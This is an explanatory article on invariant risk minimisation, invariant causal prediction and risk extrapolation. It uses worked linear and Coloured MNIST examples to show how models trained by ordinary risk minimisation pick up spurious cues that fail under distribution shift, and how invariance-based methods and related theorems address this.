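# Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation (REx): learning predictors that stay accurate when the data distribution changes

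## Background: domains, interventions and why low average error can mislead

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx) are methods for training machine learning models whose predictions stay accurate when the data change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, introduced IRM, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced REx. Both methods need training data from several sources, such as hospitals, countries or years, with a record of which source each example came from. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every source. REx pushes the model towards equal error in every source. Both rely on the idea that a relationship that is the same in all the training sources is more likely to hold in a new source than one that varies between them.

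In the standard example, most of the cow pictures in a training set show green pastures and most of the camel pictures show deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it will then fail on a cow standing on a sandy beach. The example goes back to Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which shows a commercial image recogniser's output on pictures of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the recogniser returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

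Beery and colleagues also measured the effect using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wild animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those ten and from nine other locations in the same region. The error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the gap.

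Newer and much larger models show similar drops. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reached 84.77% accuracy on African camera-trap pictures after training on them, but 16.17% on American ones. The two collections also contain different species, so the drop reflects more than a change of background. In medicine, such drops often come from differences between hospitals. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models that turn microscope images of tissue into features for diagnosis. The features predicted the hospital of origin better than the type of cancer, and the errors in cancer type were attributable to images of other classes from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 such models,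 which found none fully robust to a change of hospital.

A drop in accuracy on pictures with unusual backgrounds is only weak evidence that a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that the model may fail on such pictures for other reasons, and attributes most of the failures it examined to confusion between similar classes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested for misleading cues more directly. They generated pictures containing a known cue, such as an open umbrella in a sunny scene, and asked 15 vision-language models questions about them. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 85% of ordinary benchmark questions but 50% of those about pictures with a misleading cue. Across the 15 models, the gap ranged from about 30 to 50 percentage points. Selection explains part of the gap, because the researchers kept only cues that had already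 lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points.

In the same work, human reviewers confirmed that a spurious cue caused GPT-4o's errors on 194 of 55,911 benchmark questions, about one in 300, so few that an average easily hides them. The problem persists in later models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still starts from models that report objects absent from the picture because those objects usually appear with that background.

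### Risk, on average and at worst

A domain is one source or condition of data collection, with its own distribution Pₑ(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Many papers call it an environment. The risk of a predictor f in domain e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here ℓ is the loss function, for example the squared difference between prediction and label. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the examples from all domains and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss. ERM has statistical guarantees when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, but these don't extend to a new domain.

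The natural target for new domains is the worst-case risk, the highest value of Rₑ(f) over a stated set of possible test domains. The set must be stated because no predictor can do well in every conceivable domain. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of the cow pictures show pastures and one where 90% do. A rule that uses only the background finds 85% of the cows on average. If the set of test domains includes a beach, the rule's worst-case accuracy on cows is close to zero.

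One way to limit the set is to assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays fixed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both. A curve fitted to data from one country then works in the other, at least at altitudes that the data cover well.

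The cow example does not fit this pattern if the new domain changes how often cows appear on grass. That changes the probability that an ambiguous shape on a green background is a cow, so P(Y|X) changes too. Only a narrower relationship than P(Y|X) stays the same, and causal models give a way to state it.

### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model is a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

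Z := f(direct causes of Z, noise of Z)

The noise terms are independent of one another, and the arrows from causes to effects form no cycle. To generate an example, one draws all the noise terms and then runs the assignments, computing causes before their effects. A variable's mechanism is the rule that produces it from its direct causes and its noise.

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. The simplest kind, do(X = x), sets X to the constant x, so that X no longer depends on its causes. A milder intervention might change the shape of a mechanism or the size of its noise. A variable can predict another even when intervening on it has no effect on the other. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but releasing more storks would not raise the birth rate.

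The altitude example has the arrow altitude → temperature. The input is the cause, so P(Y|X) is the mechanism of Y, and intervening on altitude cannot change it. In many other prediction problems, the label is the cause and the input is the effect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, describe someone who intends to write a 7 and whose hand then produces an image of a 7. Here the stable part is P(X|Y), the way intentions become images, while P(Y|X) shifts whenever some digits become more common than others.

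Inputs can also include both causes and effects of Y, and IRM and REx are both meant to handle this case. They usually assume that the mechanism of Y stays fixed while the mechanisms of the inputs may change in any way. Any resulting change in P(X, Y) is called interventional shift. It includes covariate shift, since an intervention on a cause of Y changes P(X) alone. It also includes changes in P(Y|X), since an intervention on an effect of Y alters how much that effect reveals about Y. P(Y|X) can therefore change even when the mechanism of Y does not, and a predictor that uses all of X may then go wrong.

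### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables. All the noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero, and the number s differs between domains.

- X₁ is pure noise with variance s.
- Y = X₁ + N, where N has variance s.
- X₂ = Y + M, where M has variance 1.

X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. The task is to predict Y by linear regression from one or both of them, with two training domains, s = 10 and s = 20. The regression weights are:

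| Inputs | Weights at s = 10 | Weights at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

The last row follows from estimating N, the part of Y that remains unknown once X₁ is known. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals N + M, where M is measurement noise, and the best linear estimate of N from this difference is (X₂ − X₁) · s/(s + 1). Adding the estimate to X₁ gives weights of 1/(s + 1) on X₁ and s/(s + 1) on X₂. The weight on X₂ grows with s because a fixed amount of measurement noise matters less when N varies more. The best weight on X₂ therefore differs between the two training domains, even though the mechanism that generates X₂ is the same in both.

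Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both domains, but it has by far the largest training error. Its mean squared error is s, so 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while the regression on both inputs has an error of s/(s + 1), which is below 1 in each. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two domains gives the same fit as a single domain with s = 15. It puts a weight of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂, for an average error of 0.94, compared with 15 for X₁ alone. Weighting one domain more heavily still leaves most of the weight on X₂, because any mixture corresponds to some s between 10 and 20, which keeps that weight between 10/11 and 20/21.

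In a third domain with s = 10 and the intervention do(X₂ = 0), the ERM predictor has an error of 18.8, while the predictor Y = X₁ has its usual error of 10. If X₂ is instead set to one million, which Arjovsky and colleagues also allow, the ERM error is about 880 billion. No intervention on X₂ can increase the error of Y = X₁, because that predictor ignores X₂. Even without an intervention on X₂, the ERM predictor does worse than Y = X₁ when the noise is small enough. At s = 0.1, its error is 0.88, compared with 0.1 for Y = X₁.

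Changing s changes both the distribution of X₁, which is an ordinary intervention on an input, and the variance of the noise in Y, which strictly speaking alters the mechanism of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the second kind of change as long as the mean of Y given its direct causes stays the same and the noise variance stays within a finite range. Such domain-dependent label noise does not change the best rule for predicting Y from its causes, but it makes that rule's risk differ between domains, and IRM and REx treat this case differently.

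### Coloured MNIST

The second running example is an image task based on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues modified it so that colour is a misleading cue. They first gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped that label at random in 25% of cases to get the final label Y. They coloured the digit red if Y was 1 and green if Y was 0, but used the wrong colour in 20% of cases in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

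A classifier that uses only the shape can be right 75% of the time in any of the three domains, because of the random label flips. One that uses only the colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, and 10% of the time in the test domain. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. The same kind of network, trained on greyscale copies, reached 73.5% on the training domains and 73.0% on the test domain, so the shapes were learnable. IRM, trained on the coloured images, reached 66.9% on the test domain.

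Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the task to two bits so that it can be analysed exactly. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit signal X₁ equals −Y with probability α and Y otherwise. The colour signal X₂ equals −Y with probability β and Y otherwise, and its errors are independent of the digit signal's. Coloured MNIST has α = 0.25 throughout, with β = 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. The two-bit version generates both signals from Y, whereas the image task generates the label from the digit's shape, but the joint distribution of the three variables is the same.

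Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average of Y given the two signals. Across the pooled training domains, β averages 0.15. When both signals are +1, the label is +1 with probability (0.75 × 0.85)/(0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 0.944, so ERM predicts 0.889. When the digit signal is +1 and the colour signal is −1, the same calculation gives −0.308. The prediction always has the same sign as the colour signal, and the digit signal affects only its size, which is larger when the two signals agree.

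With a loss of half the squared error, the ERM predictor has a risk of 0.167 at β = 0.1 and 0.269 at β = 0.2. The best predictor that uses only the digit outputs 0.5 or −0.5 and has a risk of 0.375 at every β, so it is clearly worse on the training data. But at β = 0.9, ERM has a risk of 0.985 and gets the sign wrong 90% of the time. Even always predicting 0 would give a lower risk, 0.5. The ERM risk rises linearly with β and passes the digit-only risk at about β = 0.30, so ERM is a better choice than ignoring colour unless we expect the test domains to shift beyond that point.

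In both examples, the spurious feature, the one whose relation to the label changes between domains, lowers the training error. ERM can also go wrong when the spurious feature does not lower it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent pick up spurious features even on easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. They trace this to two kinds of skew that a spurious correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

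### What shuffling throws away

A learner cannot tell from the pooled data that colour is the unreliable signal. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a second version of the two-bit task, in which colour has a stable relation to the label and shape does not. The table shows how often each signal disagrees with the label.

| Version | Signal | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
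| Stable shape | Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Stable shape | Colour | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Stable colour | Shape | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Stable colour | Colour | 15% | 15% | 15% |

When the domains are pooled, the two versions have the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. In both versions, shape and colour are both right in 63.75% of cases, only shape is right in 11.25%, only colour is right in 21.25%, and both are wrong in 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the pooled examples therefore cannot tell the two versions apart, however many examples it has. If it also has the domain labels, it can tell them apart by counting disagreements within each domain.

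Lin and colleagues built the second version as an image dataset and trained a model on each version with ERM. Training accuracy was 86.4% with stable shape and 86.3% with stable colour. In the test domains, where the unstable signal disagrees with the label 90% of the time, accuracy was 14.5% with stable shape and 80.1% with stable colour. Both models relied mostly on colour, which was the stable feature only in the second version. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for a pooled distribution that mixes several domains, another data-generating process with different invariant features yields the same distribution. Identifying the invariant features without domain labels therefore requires either extra information about each example or an assumption about what spurious features look like.

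Researchers commonly discard those labels. Arjovsky and colleagues recount that the handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that MNIST's makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test error a fair estimate of the error on new data from the same mixture, but it also removes the record of what varied between writers.

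## Causal mechanisms as relationships that do not change

Keeping the domain labels lets a learner search for relationships that are the same in every domain. The argument that such relationships are causal has three premises:

1. The domains differ only by interventions on variables other than Y, so the mechanism of Y is the same in all of them.
2. The inputs include every direct cause of Y.
3. For any other set of inputs, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two domains.

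The first two premises imply that the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every domain. When the causes take the value x, the mechanism gives Y = f(x, N), where the noise N is independent of the causes, so the distribution of Y does not depend on whether x arose naturally or through an intervention. Economists have discussed this property since the 1940s under the name autonomy. If the third premise also holds, only the direct causes have this property, so one can search for them by looking for variables whose relationship with Y does not change.

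### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this argument into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). The faster of their two versions for linear models works as follows:

1. For each subset of the inputs, including the empty set, regress Y on that subset using the data from all domains, and compute the residuals.
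2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every domain. Reject the subset if the p-value is below a chosen level α, such as 0.05.
3. Output the inputs that belong to every subset that passed. If no subset passed, output nothing.

A variant of the earlier linear example shows the steps. As before, Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M, but now N and M both have variance 1 in every domain, and only the variance of X₁ changes, from 10 to 20. With unlimited data, the four subsets give these results:

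| Inputs | Weights in domain 1 | Weights in domain 2 | Residual variance in domains 1 and 2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11 and 21 | No |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 11/12 | 21/22 | 0.92 and 0.95 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

Two subsets pass, and X₁ is the only input in both, so ICP correctly outputs X₁.

Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only direct causes of Y. The proof does not need the third premise. The set of all direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test accepts it, the intersection of the accepted subsets can contain only direct causes. Errors on other subsets cannot then add a false cause, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of tests.

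There are 2ᵖ subsets of p inputs, so each extra input doubles the number to test. Peters and colleagues looked for causes of completing a college degree in data on 4,739 American pupils, treating pupils who lived near a four-year college and those who lived further away as two domains. Of 8,192 subsets of the recorded attributes, 1,565 passed, and only two attributes had a significant effect, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree. For larger problems, one can limit the size of the subsets or first use ordinary regression to shortlist the inputs, but the guarantee then depends on the shortlist containing all the true causes.

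ICP is also conservative and can miss true causes. With only one domain, the empty set always passes, so the output is empty. When the domains differ only slightly, many subsets pass, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, notes that their intersection can be small or empty. ICP can miss causes even when the interventions are strong. In an example from Peters and colleagues, the first domain has Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, where the noise terms of A and B have the same distribution. The second domain sets A to 0, and the third sets B to 0. Y has the same distribution in all three domains, so the empty set passes and ICP finds neither cause.

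In simulations with linear Gaussian models, ICP kept the rate of false discoveries below 5%, while competing methods' error rates reached 40% or more. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method designed for non-Gaussian noise.

Peters and colleagues also tested ICP on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, treating 160 measurements of ordinary yeast and 1,479 of strains with one gene deleted as two domains. They shortlisted ten candidate causes per gene and tested subsets of at most three. They then checked the resulting cause-effect pairs against deletion experiments held out of the analysis. Of the eight pairs ICP identified that could be checked, six were correct, whereas random guessing would be correct 9.2% of the time. The top eight pairs from each competing method included only one or two correct ones. When Peters and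 colleagues relaxed the requirement on model fit, 9 of 21 pairs were correct, a lower proportion but still far above chance.

### When a premise fails

If there is an intervention on Y in one of the domains, the first premise fails, and usually no subset passes. This happens in the original linear example, where the noise in Y differs between the domains. The residual variance of the regression on X₁ doubles, so ICP rejects that subset along with the other three. IRM is more tolerant of domain-dependent label noise because, as *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) points out, its underlying condition concerns only the mean of Y given the chosen features, whereas ICP requires the whole distribution to be the same.

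The second premise can fail without harm if the hidden cause of Y is independent of the observed causes and no domain intervenes on it, because it then acts as extra noise. A hidden variable H that affects both Y and an observed cause of Y is harder to handle. Suppose that A affects B, B affects Y, H affects both B and Y, and the domains intervene on A. A high value of B then suggests a high H in a domain where A is usually low, but not in one where A is usually high. The distribution of Y given B therefore changes between domains, but the distributions of Y given A alone and given both A and B do not. ICP outputs A, which is only an indirect cause of Y, and misses the direct cause B.

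Peters and colleagues prove that, even with such errors, the output contains only direct or indirect causes of Y if independences in the data reflect the causal graph and not a coincidental cancellation. Another method, backShift, handles hidden common causes in linear systems by comparing covariance matrices between domains. The contribution of the hidden causes is the same in each domain, so the comparison removes it.

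The third premise is almost never true as stated. If Z is neither a cause nor an effect of Y, adding it to the direct causes leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the larger set is invariant too. Patel proves that if the domains disturb enough of the system, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and no effect of Y. The direct causes are then the smallest invariant set, so intersecting the invariant sets recovers them.

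"Enough" here means that the domains meet two conditions. Every set that contains an effect of Y must fail the invariance test, and so must every set that lacks a direct cause of Y. The table violates the first condition because no domain disturbs X₂, so the set {X₁, X₂} passes. ICP still finds the right answer there, but a method that picked the invariant set with the lowest error would include X₂. The example with A and B violates the second condition, and ICP finds no causes there.

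### Nonlinear relationships

The guarantee also depends on a valid test, and a linear test can fail badly on nonlinear data. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example in which the domains shift X₁:

- Y = X₁ + ½X₁² + noise
- X₂ = ½X₁² − X₁ + Y + noise

When the two noise terms have equal variance, the squared terms cancel and the best prediction of Y from both inputs is exactly X₁ + ½X₂. No other subset of the inputs gives a linear fit with stable residuals, so linear ICP outputs both inputs, even though X₂ is an effect of Y.

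The nonlinear version of ICP tests whether Y is independent of the domain label given the chosen inputs, and keeps the other steps the same. No test of this kind is valid without further assumptions, so the guarantee becomes approximate. Patel found that two natural test designs rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied the nonlinear version to national fertility rates, with continents as domains. Three subsets passed, one containing the under-five mortality rate and two the infant mortality rate. The two rates are highly correlated and can often substitute for each other, so no input appeared in all three subsets. The researchers could still conclude, at their chosen confidence level, that at least one of the two rates was a cause. They then predicted the change in fertility from 1973 to 2008 on continents left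 out of the analysis. Intervals designed to contain the true change at least 80% of the time did so for 88% of countries. Intervals from a random forest using all the inputs were typically much narrower and contained the true change for 61% of countries.

### Finding causes and predicting well

A predictor that works well in new domains can use variables that are not causes of the target. In the table, predicting from X₁ and X₂ together has half the error of predicting from X₁ alone, and this advantage remains in any new domain that changes only X₁. But if a new domain sets X₂ to 0, the two-input predictor becomes ½X₁, and its error rises to 3.5 when X₁ has variance 10, while the error of predicting from X₁ alone stays at 1. Whether to use X₂ therefore depends on which interventions we expect in the test domains.

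The two-bit version of Coloured MNIST shows more clearly how finding causes differs from predicting well. Neither signal causes Y there, so a predictor restricted to causes could only guess, with 50% accuracy, while the digit signal gives 75%. ICP selects no variables, because Y is equally often +1 and −1 in each domain, so the empty set passes its invariance test. The image task has the same joint distribution, so ICP selects nothing there either, although the digit's shape does cause the label. A method designed only to predict well can use the digit signal whether or not it causes the label.

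The direction of causation matters again if the digit signal itself shifts. Suppose the signal is +1 in 70% of the examples in a new domain, up from 50%. If the shape causes the label, Y is still +1 with probability 75% when the signal is +1. If the label causes the shape, the shift implies that 90% of the labels are now +1, and Y is +1 with probability 96% when the signal is +1. A learner that has to adapt to both kinds of shift needs to know whether the shape causes the label or the reverse.

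### Does robustness require a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret in a domain is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable there. They show that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

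- The decision does not affect the other variables that determine the utility. This holds in ordinary prediction, where guessing a label does not change it.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so there is something to adapt to.
- The agent has low regret under all local interventions and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it at a constant or adding 1.
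- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Adapting to unknown shifts is harder, so the conclusion covers agents that can do that as well.

The theorem also covers only variables with finitely many values and excludes some finely tuned environments.

The proof recovers the causal model by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose X and Y are binary and the agent earns 1 for guessing Y correctly. We tell it that, with probability q, someone sets Y to 0, and otherwise someone sets X to 1 and leaves Y alone. If P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.8(1 − q). An optimal agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when this reaches 0.5, at q = 0.375, so an observer can calculate the 0.8 from the value of q at the switch. Repeating this with do(X = 0) and comparing the results shows whether intervening on X affects Y. If the agent's regret is at most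 0.05, it may switch slightly too early or too late, and the observer's estimate is then off by at most about 5%.

For an optimal agent, Richens and Everitt recover the full causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. If the agent has a small regret δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is sufficient for finding policies with low regret.

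This does not imply that a model trained with IRM or REx contains a causal model. The theorem applies to agents that come close to the best possible performance in each domain, whereas an invariant predictor may perform much worse in exchange for stability, as Y = X₁ does in the original linear example. The theorem also requires robustness to a very large set of shifts, including interventions on hidden variables. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model, but their theorem does not prove this.

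Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later relaxed the first assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extending the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot moving objects in a factory.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers new goals in a fixed environment instead of new domains. It proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned the environment's transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action). The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole environment. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need such a model. Transition probabilities generally don't reveal whether X causes Y or Y causes X when both change in the same time step. The paper concludes that adapting to new domains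 requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

These theorems concern the information contained in an agent's policy, and don't require the agent to store a causal graph or receive one from its designers. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports experiments in which models with and without a causal graph had the same error outside their training distribution when they observed the whole environment. The correct graph helped when the models observed only part of the environment.

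## Invariant risk minimisation: one classifier that is best in every domain

ICP chooses among subsets of the inputs. In image classification the inputs are pixels, and no subset of the pixels represents the shape of a digit. IRM instead learns a function of the inputs, and it also tolerates label noise that varies by domain.

### The definition

Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input X into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, w(Φ(X)), which they write as w∘Φ. They use the word "classifier" even when Y is a number. Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of domains if a single w has the lowest possible risk on those features in every domain of the set:

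Rₑ(w∘Φ) ≤ Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) for every classifier w̄ and every domain e

For squared error, this is a condition on the mean of Y. If w can be any function, it can take a separate value for each feature value h, and the value with the lowest error is the mean of Y among examples with Φ(X) = h. One w can therefore be optimal in domains 1 and 2 only if

E₁[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E₂[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every h that occurs in both. Conversely, if the means agree, the function that returns them is optimal in both domains. The same equivalence holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification. For a binary label, the best output is the log odds of Y given h, and each value of the log odds corresponds to exactly one mean. If h determines Y with certainty, the best log odds are infinite and no w reaches the minimum. For such cases, Kamath and colleagues require only that a single w can come as close as we like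 to the minimum in every domain.

In the original linear example, the representation Φ(X) = X₁ satisfies the invariance condition because the mean of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both domains. X₂ does not satisfy it, because its regression weight differs between the two domains.

The definition places no restriction on feature values that occur in only one domain. Suppose each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark on the images and Φ includes this mark. Then no feature value occurs in two hospitals, so Φ satisfies the definition whatever else it includes. The definition is useful only when feature values overlap between domains.

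For the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, one can check every representation. There are four combinations of digit signal and colour signal, and a representation can only merge some of them into groups, which it can do in 15 ways. Kamath and colleagues show that three of these groupings are invariant:

- One group for all four combinations. The mean of Y is 0, so the predictor always outputs 0.
- One group for each value of the digit signal. The means are 0.5 and −0.5, which gives the digit-only predictor.
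- One group where the two signals agree and one where they disagree. The mean of Y is 0 in both, so the predictor again always outputs 0.

### The optimisation problem

Since a useless predictor can be invariant, IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk in the training domains:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimising Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over w̄ in every training domain e

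In the two-bit task, the IRM constraint rules out the ERM predictor, even though that predictor has a lower training risk than the digit-only predictor. IRM selects the digit-only predictor because it has a lower risk than always predicting 0.

The hope is that a predictor invariant across the training domains will also be invariant across new domains. Arjovsky and colleagues state that if the training domains include every domain that valid interventions can produce, the only invariant predictor is the mean of Y given its direct causes, which also has the lowest worst-case risk. With only a few training domains, other predictors can also be invariant across them. Their paper gives a theorem on how many domains suffice for linear models.

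The problem has two levels, because checking whether a pair (Φ, w) meets the constraint requires solving a separate training problem in each domain, and the solutions change whenever Φ changes. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) later treated this as a game between the domains in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Each domain has its own classifier, and the model predicts with their average. The algorithm takes the domains in turn and adjusts each one's classifier to lower that domain's risk. At an equilibrium, changing any one domain's classifier alone cannot lower that domain's risk. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria give exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted. Neural networks of arbitrary depth with ReLU activation meet this condition. In their experiments, the game's accuracy was similar to or better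 than the original method's and varied much less.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues themselves turned the two-level problem into a single objective for gradient descent. They first replaced the constraint with a penalty:

Σₑ [Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)]

D measures how far w is from the best classifier in domain e, and λ is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 the objective is ordinary ERM.

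To choose D, they took the case of a linear w and squared error. The best weights wₑ in domain e then solve the normal equations of least squares:

Eₑ[ΦΦᵀ] wₑ = Eₑ[ΦY]

The squared distance between w and wₑ is a poor choice for D, as the linear example shows. Let the features be X₁ and cX₂, where training can change c, and let w = (1, 0). The prediction is X₁ whatever c is, but unless c is 0, each domain's best classifier can use X₂ through the second feature. At s = 10, the best weights are 1/11 on the first feature and 10/(11c) on the second. As c shrinks towards 0, the second weight grows to compensate, and the distance tends to infinity. At c = 0, the second feature disappears, w = (1, 0) becomes optimal, and the distance drops to 0. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore push c away from 0, which is the correct value.

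The alternative is to measure how far w is from satisfying the normal equations, which avoids solving for wₑ:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖Eₑ[ΦΦᵀ] w − Eₑ[ΦY]‖²

In the example, this equals (cs)². It is smooth and reaches 0 only at c = 0. The two penalties at s = 10 are:

| c | Squared distance between classifiers | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
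| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training could still bring this penalty close to zero without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving every feature and doubling w leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the penalty by four, and this step can be repeated.

Arjovsky and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. This does not limit the possible predictors, because any change to w can be made in Φ instead. Even w = (1, 0, …, 0) is enough, although only the first feature then affects the prediction. Since the other features are unused, Φ can output a single number with w = 1, which makes Φ the whole predictor.

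With a single feature, the violation of the normal equations is Eₑ[Φ²] − Eₑ[ΦY]. This is half the derivative of the mean squared error Eₑ[(wΦ − Y)²] with respect to w, taken at w = 1. Other losses, such as cross-entropy, have such a derivative too, so the penalty extends to them. The result is IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in domain e. For the ERM predictor in the two-bit task, it is −0.042 in the domain where colour is wrong 10% of the time and +0.042 in the one where colour is wrong 20% of the time, so the predictions are too cautious for the first domain and too confident for the second. For the digit-only predictor, the derivative is 0 in both. If a model has several outputs, such as one score per class, they are all multiplied by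 the same w.

In practice, one estimates the derivative from small random batches of examples. Squaring this noisy estimate overestimates the squared derivative on average, by the variance of the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the estimates from two independent batches, which gives the right value on average. IRMv1 is still used in this form. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to misleading cues in text classification.

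### Which linear predictors pass

Reducing the classifier to the number 1 might seem to discard most of the original definition. Theorem 4 of the IRM paper shows that for linear predictors it discards nothing. Let v be the weights of a linear predictor, and let each domain's risk be a convex, differentiable function of v. The theorem states that one can write v as Φᵀw, where Φ is a matrix and w is an optimal linear classifier on its features in every domain, if and only if

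v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every domain e

The left side is the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty, because multiplying the predictions by w means multiplying v by w.

For the forward direction, suppose that w is optimal on the features in domain e. The gradient ∇Rₑ(v) then has no component along any direction in which changing w can move v. Rescaling w moves v along itself, so v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0. For the converse, suppose that v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every domain, and take the prediction v · X as the only feature. The possible predictors are then the multiples of v. The risk is convex and its slope along this line is 0 at v, so no other multiple has a lower risk in any domain. The classifier w = 1 is therefore optimal in every domain.

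In the linear example, with mean squared error as the risk, the theorem gives the following for the predictors Y = X₁ and Y = X₂:

| Weights v | Domain | Gradient of the risk at v | v · gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | s = 10 | (0, −20) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | s = 20 | (0, −40) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | s = 10 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | s = 20 | (0, 2) | 2 |

At v = (1, 0), the gradient is far from zero, because giving some weight to X₂ would lower the risk in both domains. But the gradient is perpendicular to v, so rescaling the prediction would not lower the risk, and v passes. At v = (0, 1), a slightly smaller weight would lower the risk in both domains. The best weight is 20/21 in one domain and 40/41 in the other, so no nonzero multiple of X₂ passes in both.

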